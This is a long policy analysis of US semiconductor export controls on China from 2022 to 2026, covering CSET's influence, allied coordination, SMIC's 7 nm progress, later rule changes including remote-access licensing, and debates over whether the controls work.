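Khan and Flynn had wanted China to keep depending on imported chips. Sullivan announced a different aim on 16 September 2022. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes him as saying that the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead," but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Kendler later gave this aim as the purpose of the October rule.

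One reason for the change was that selective sales had failed to keep chips from the military. In 2015, the United States stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. Allen wrote that the university obtained the banned chips through shell companies and still built new supercomputers with them. Khan had pointed to a different result of the restrictions, which was that Chinese supercomputing centres had turned to Chinese-designed processors. Either outcome weakens the case for denying chips only to selected buyers, since the military either gets American chips anyway or helps create a market for Chinese ones.

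The other reason was the importance officials attached to AI itself. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology he expected to matter most over the coming decade. On this view, a general lead in AI is a military advantage, so there is little point in separating civilian from military buyers. The thresholds fit the aim of a general lead. According to Allen, the administration intended to keep them fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so the gap would grow every year.

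These reasons justify different policies. Better tracking of chips could in principle make civilian sales acceptable again if the concern is leakage to the military, but not if it is China's overall strength in AI. The official text relies mostly on military and surveillance uses, but a ban on all buyers makes more sense as an attempt to slow Chinese AI in general. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, was harsher, telling The Wire China in 2025 that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition. Sullivan replied, in effect, that frontier AI brings strategic, military and intelligence advantages together. His position is coherent, but in taking it he concedes that the controls reach well beyond the Chinese armed forces.

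### Japan and the Netherlands

The administration had spent months asking Japan and the Netherlands to impose their own controls, but both were reluctant. In October 2022 it imposed U.S. controls without them. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the United States was "willing to go this alone as a down payment" to show its allies that it would bear some of the cost.

The risk was that ASML or Tokyo Electron would supply what American companies no longer could. They might also develop machines without American technology, which would fall outside the foreign direct product rule. American toolmakers were already complaining that they would lose ground to foreign rivals.

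Talks with the Netherlands and Japan sped up after the rule came out. Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the United States in restricting exports. Kendler had said that BIS would propose its new equipment controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the agreement came through talks among the main equipment-supplying countries, the smaller forum that Khan had recommended.

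After agreeing in principle, the three governments still differed widely over which tools and companies to restrict and whether their citizens could service machines in China. The American rules were stricter on each point. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with the United States. The United States probably hastened the agreement by acting first, but pressure also played a large part. An ally that joins under pressure has less incentive to enforce the controls strictly or to extend them.

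### Early objections

Some critics attacked the policy in September 2022, when only the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD were public. Chinese AI chip designers had struggled to win customers from Nvidia, which had 95% of the Chinese market by one estimate, and the restrictions seemed likely to help them win those customers. Khan had given much the same warning about controlling chips before fabs. Allen accepted the reasoning but argued that the October rule addressed the problem, because Chinese designers would now find it hard to get advanced chips made at home or abroad. The critics' objection would apply again if Chinese fabs kept improving despite the manufacturing controls.

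The breadth of the rule drew criticism too. CSET had warned four months earlier that an embargo would hurt allies and the American chip industry. Nvidia earned 21% of its revenue in China in 2022, and a former Commerce official recalled that the company wanted no limit at all. China called the controls "technological bullying" and opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in December, arguing that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to restrict ordinary trade.

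Kendler answered that the controls covered only the most advanced chips and supercomputers. She said reviewers would consider whether a buyer could get the same item from another country, and that the terms for allied-owned fabs and the temporary licence would limit disruption. She agreed that joint controls work better than unilateral ones. Her defence is persuasive about the range of products, because companies could still sell most chips freely. It does not answer the objection about buyers, because above the thresholds a hospital or a games company faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

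### How much of this was CSET's doing?

Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the AI commission were the two institutions outside government that most influenced the policy. Their staff's careers and the similarities between the plan and the rule support his claim. But much of the policy had other origins, some older than CSET's detailed proposals.

The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, with disappointing results. Suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which became its successors' most important legal tool. It also restricted SMIC and pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale of an EUV machine. McGuire said he and his colleagues had learned from these measures that the United States could cut China off.

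Evidence about weapons research also mattered. In 2015 BIS stated that two Chinese supercomputers containing American processors were believed to be used for nuclear weapons work. In April 2021 it blacklisted the chip designer Phytium and six other organisations for supporting China's military. BIS cited both actions in the October rule and noted that the computing facilities at such organisations helped to design hypersonic missiles. With this evidence and these legal tools, the US government would probably have tightened controls further even without CSET.

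Without CSET's work, the US government might not have written the same rule. Earlier measures singled out companies or machines, and *The United States Announces Export Controls* calls them "scattershot." Allen told Fortune (2022) that the chip bans were much tougher than anything Trump had imposed. CSET's main contribution was to show how to combine separate restrictions into a system, with a technical threshold for all of China and controls at several points in the supply chain. It also trained some of the people who could write such a rule.

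One objection to that role is that a private foundation gained influence over foreign policy that no voter had given it. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's launch because it was concerned about advanced AI, and within three years former CSET staff were helping to write rules that affected billions of dollars of trade. The objection is somewhat stronger because BIS, citing urgency, put the rule into effect before inviting public comments. Allen's favourable analysis also had philanthropic funding, from Schmidt Futures, the venture of Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the AI commission.

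Several facts count against the stronger version of this charge, that the foundation's money determined the policy. CSET published its proposals, so anyone could criticise them. Congress had created the AI commission, the president approved the controls, and both parties in Congress welcomed them. The most disputed part, the restriction on chips for civilian buyers, went against CSET's published advice. This last fact is a better defence of CSET than of Khan and his former colleagues, who helped to design the rule. The funding helped to put them in a position to advise, but there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for these controls or had a say in their terms.

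## How the forecasts and the controls have fared, 2022–2026

CSET's early reports made four forecasts that events can now test:

- Without foreign tools, China's fabs would eventually manage 90 nm at best.
- China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines, and might never succeed.
- China was unlikely to cut off raw materials in a serious way.
- Equipment companies would lose little revenue in the long run.

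The 90 nm and revenue forecasts assumed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would jointly deny China a wide range of advanced equipment, which they never fully did.

### How SMIC reached 7 nm

Khan based the 90 nm figure on China's own toolmaking in 2019, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was developing a 90 nm lithography machine. Chinese fabs would have to fall back on such machines only if they lost both EUV and ArF immersion lithography, along with advanced deposition, etching and process-control tools. Of the two kinds of lithography, only EUV has remained unavailable to them. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024. The bans on immersion sales covered only particular Chinese companies, so others could still buy the machines.

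An immersion machine cannot print the finest patterns of a 7 nm chip directly. The narrowest line it can print, with an equal gap beside it, is k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. With a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, the limit is about 36 nm. The pattern can therefore repeat every 72 nm at best, and in practice about every 80 nm. The "7 nm" in the node's name no longer matches any real length, but a 7 nm chip does need some lines to repeat every 40 nm or less.

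SMIC gets around the limit by repeated patterning. In one common version, the fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film behind, so the pattern repeats every 40 nm instead of every 80 nm. A second round reduces the spacing to 20 nm. Every round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and small alignment errors build up, so more chips fail.

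In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), the analyst Paul Triolo estimated that SMIC had enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. When CSET surveyed the industry, SMIC could process 6,000 a month at 14 nm. Triolo estimated that China could make at most 3 million AI chips a year, assuming 100,000 wafers with 30 working chips on each. But he also reported that fewer than ten of the roughly sixty chips on a wafer of Huawei's Ascend AI chips worked. At that rate, the same 100,000 wafers would yield fewer than a million working chips.

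The 90 nm forecast is untested because its condition was never met. Khan made a more useful prediction in 2021, when he wrote that the Dutch refusal to ship EUV machines limited China's fabs to 7 nm. That has held up fairly well. SMIC makes some 5 nm chips, but in early 2026 Triolo knew of no clear evidence that any product used its 5 nm process at commercial scale.

### China's own lithography machines

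SMEE planned to finish an immersion machine for 28 nm in late 2022, but the first one reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025, according to Triolo. By early 2026 SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, which is half-owned by SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. SMIC did not yet need Chinese machines for its 7 nm lines, because it had bought enough from ASML.

Progress on EUV is harder to judge. Triolo discusses a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers had helped build a Chinese prototype, which could generate EUV light but not yet make chips. Reuters suggested that a production machine would not arrive before 2030. In Triolo's best case, which he calls speculative, Huawei's network of companies produces small numbers of chips below 5 nm in 2027.

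Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors, because EUV light does not pass through ordinary lenses. These mirrors must stay clean while a laser blasts droplets of tin nearby. China also lacks a proven domestic supplier of the electron-beam machines that write the most advanced EUV photomasks. Khan forecast that China would need at least a decade, until 2031 or later. This would be slightly too pessimistic about China if a machine arrived in 2030, and badly wrong in Triolo's best case, but nobody has yet shown a Chinese machine in commercial production.

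### Measuring the toolmakers

CSET's Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise track China's progress through the Supply Chain Explorer, an online database of market shares. Equipment companies report their revenue to the research firm TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and modelling. CSET then calculates each country's share of the world market. In July 2025 CSET published results for 2019–2024, and Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, added figures for 2025:

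| Tool | Change in China's share, 2019–2024 | China's share, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polishing (CMP), which flattens the wafer | +8 points | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | close to zero | 0.2% |

China's largest gain in 2025 was 2.8 points in ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. This followed five years of losses. Chinese companies lost market share that year in every main category of packaging and testing tools. Their progress in deposition tools was also uneven. In 2024 they had less than 1% of the market for the most advanced kind, which lays down films one layer of atoms at a time.

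This pattern matches Khan's 2021 judgement that China's best prospects lay outside lithography. It also helps explain SMIC's success, because repeated patterning relies heavily on etching and deposition.

Market share lags behind technical progress, and the figures leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, which could hide part of Huawei's effort. China has also blacklisted TechInsights for its reporting on Huawei's chips, which may make future data harder to collect.

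World shares also understate Chinese toolmakers' position at home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* cites an estimate that domestic tools made up 35% of the equipment in Chinese fabs in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) puts domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market at 21% in the second quarter of 2025. The estimates differ too much to give a precise level, but both are well above analysts' 10–15% estimate for 2023.

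### Tighter rules, then reversals

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and relied on processing power, both total and per unit of chip area. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The old threshold of 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers equals 4,800 TPP, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

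In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted more Chinese fabs and toolmakers. The toolmakers included Hwatsing, which was behind most of China's gains in polishing tools. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

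In April 2025 the new administration began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. It reversed course in July and later agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without weakening China's drive to replace American chips.

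Chinese retaliation contributed to the H20 reversal. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and manufacturers soon ran short. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had agreed to H20 sales as part of a deal over magnets.

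Of CSET's four forecasts, this is the clearest failure. China imposed the rare-earth restrictions in response to American tariffs rather than chip controls, but they showed that it was willing to use rare earths as leverage and that doing so worked. Triolo expected China's rare-earth controls to make Japan more reluctant to align its equipment rules with Washington's.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

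In November 2026 the United States moved back towards tighter controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a review of the policy published on 2 December, describes the events that led to this. Leaks revealed ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Reports followed that the Commerce Department had paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Huang resigned, and Commerce later blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations.

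BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access to AI chips days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule mainly requires a licence when a seller knows that its AI chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

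Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have the same processing power, so the rule would cover a cluster less than half the size of DeepSeek's. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay below the limit by spreading its work over several sites. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

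Khan's option 8 was meant to close the remote-access loophole. He wanted large cloud purchases to require a licence if exporting the same chips would require one, but he did not know which legal tool would work, because renting a chip does not involve exporting it. BIS solved the problem by regulating the sale of chips according to how the data centre will use them. The new rule is broader than option 8 because it covers all large Chinese customers, whereas Khan wanted to stop only dangerous uses. It also lacks the agreement he sought with other countries that host cloud services.

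In early December the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad while still licensing H200 sales to China. Congress may resolve this inconsistency. The Democrats won the November elections, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that many Republicans also support a bill for tighter controls.

### Finding smuggled chips

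All of these rules depend on knowing where chips are, and BIS has few people to look for them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require chips to report their location. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Kyle Miller assessed the idea in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They found it "indisputable" that smugglers were diverting AI chips to China, though nobody knows how many.

They compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred a combination of "pings" and physical inspections. In a ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested, so an inspector then has to check in person.

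CSET concluded that such a system would be affordable, generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its supporters had not considered its weaknesses enough. It proposed letting companies try different methods before BIS required any of them. It also recommended that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after resale, and that a certified third party run the servers. Tracking would not solve the problem that the November rule addresses, because a customer in China can use a chip remotely while the chip stays where it should be.

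### Have the controls sped up China's chip industry?

Triolo argues that the chokepoint strategy has failed. Chinese fabs that lost foreign tools turned to domestic toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, which gained years of production experience as a result. The memory maker YMTC now has a production line with only domestic tools. Triolo expects new Chinese fabs to be able to run on 50% domestic equipment by 2028.

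Gregory Allen defends the controls in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (CSIS, late 2024). He points out that in 2015 China set targets for replacing foreign equipment, including a domestic immersion machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology in 2019, when it faced no significant controls. China also came to dominate solar cells without American controls to spur it. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast before 2022 and has grown somewhat more slowly since.

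Allen shows that China would have tried to replace foreign tools even without the controls, but Triolo has the better evidence on how quickly fabs adopted the replacements. By CSET's figures, China's share of the polishing-tool market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the controls began. In 2021, Khan had instead expected Chinese toolmakers to lose customers because there would be fewer advanced fabs. That might have happened if the controls had stopped the fabs from growing, but the fabs could still get enough foreign lithography machines to expand, and the controls gave them a strong reason to buy everything else from Chinese suppliers.

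Faster progress in tools does not by itself make the controls a mistake, because they also reduce the computing power China has in the meantime. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies:

| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
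| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if strict enforcement makes China's production grow quickly, as the critics argue, the American lead in 2030 would be no smaller than under looser controls and slow Chinese growth. On these estimates, the lead would be 12 times in 2027 under strict enforcement, compared with 7 times under looser controls, and 5 times in 2030 in both cases. The critics' case is stronger after 2030, because China would then have an industry that no foreign government could cut off.

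### Have they cost American companies their research money?

A month before the first rule, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that limits on older equipment would hurt American companies and do little to stop Chinese innovation. Toolmakers spend part of their revenue on research, so a lasting loss of Chinese sales could weaken the American lead.

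Foreign toolmakers' sales to China have grown so far. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. In 2024 China bought $38 billion of products from the five leading foreign suppliers, according to Caixin Global, and accounted for 36% of revenue at both ASML and Applied Materials. Silverado (2026) reports that China's equipment imports reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025.

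Khan's forecast of small losses therefore looks correct, but mostly for a reason he did not give. He expected Chinese orders to fall and new fabs elsewhere to make up the loss. Instead, Chinese companies bought large amounts of older equipment and stockpiled tools before the next round of controls. Stockpiling cannot last, and Tokyo Electron already expects China's share of its sales to fall. The forecast will face a harder test when Chinese fabs have used up their stocks and can choose between foreign and domestic tools.

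American toolmakers have also already moved production abroad, partly to avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. Allen found that their sales in China were nearly equal to American equipment exports to China in 2016, but 3.1 times those exports by 2024. The companies kept the revenue, while some of the factory jobs went to places such as Singapore and Malaysia.

Khan feared that a broad ban would irreparably harm chip designers. That has not happened, largely because companies outside China want more AI chips than the industry can make. The controls would cost Nvidia more if demand were weaker.

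### Do controls always widen and leak?

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its best-known failure came in the 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* gives a later example. In the early 2000s the United States tried to keep powerful processors from China, but companies make chips in enormous numbers and buyers can substitute older ones. The attempt also led China to try harder to build its own.

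The recent controls have widened from chips and tools to memory and then rented computing, but some restricted goods have still got through. Triolo reports that TSMC made Huawei-designed chips through a third party, and that Huawei's own fabs use ASML machines, some of which it probably bought through intermediaries. Khan had thought equipment was unlikely to be diverted this way, because the machines fill rooms and their makers usually install them.

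In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and wants the government to combine narrow restrictions with steady investment in innovation. This is similar to CSET's original plan, since Khan also proposed research funding, subsidies for fabs and more visas for engineers.

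Other analysts think the leaks come from choices that governments could change. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) call for a joint effort with allies to cut off China's access to equipment. Allen argues that half measures are the worst option, because they push China towards self-reliance almost as strongly as strict controls would but bring much less of the benefit.

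Servicing is the best example of a remaining gap in the controls. SMIC's advanced lines run on ASML machines that need maintenance, and Triolo himself writes that the lines' future depends heavily on Dutch licensing. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing the machines, SMIC's output would probably fall well before China could replace them. But the Dutch government would bear much of the burden, and American sales of H200s to China make it harder for Washington to ask the Dutch to act.

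How easily buyers can evade a control also depends on the product. No complete EUV machine is known to have reached China, because only ASML makes them and they are huge and expensive. AI chips are small, and Nvidia sells millions of them. The equipment controls that CSET prioritized are therefore easier to enforce than the chip controls that have since taken up most of US policymakers' attention.
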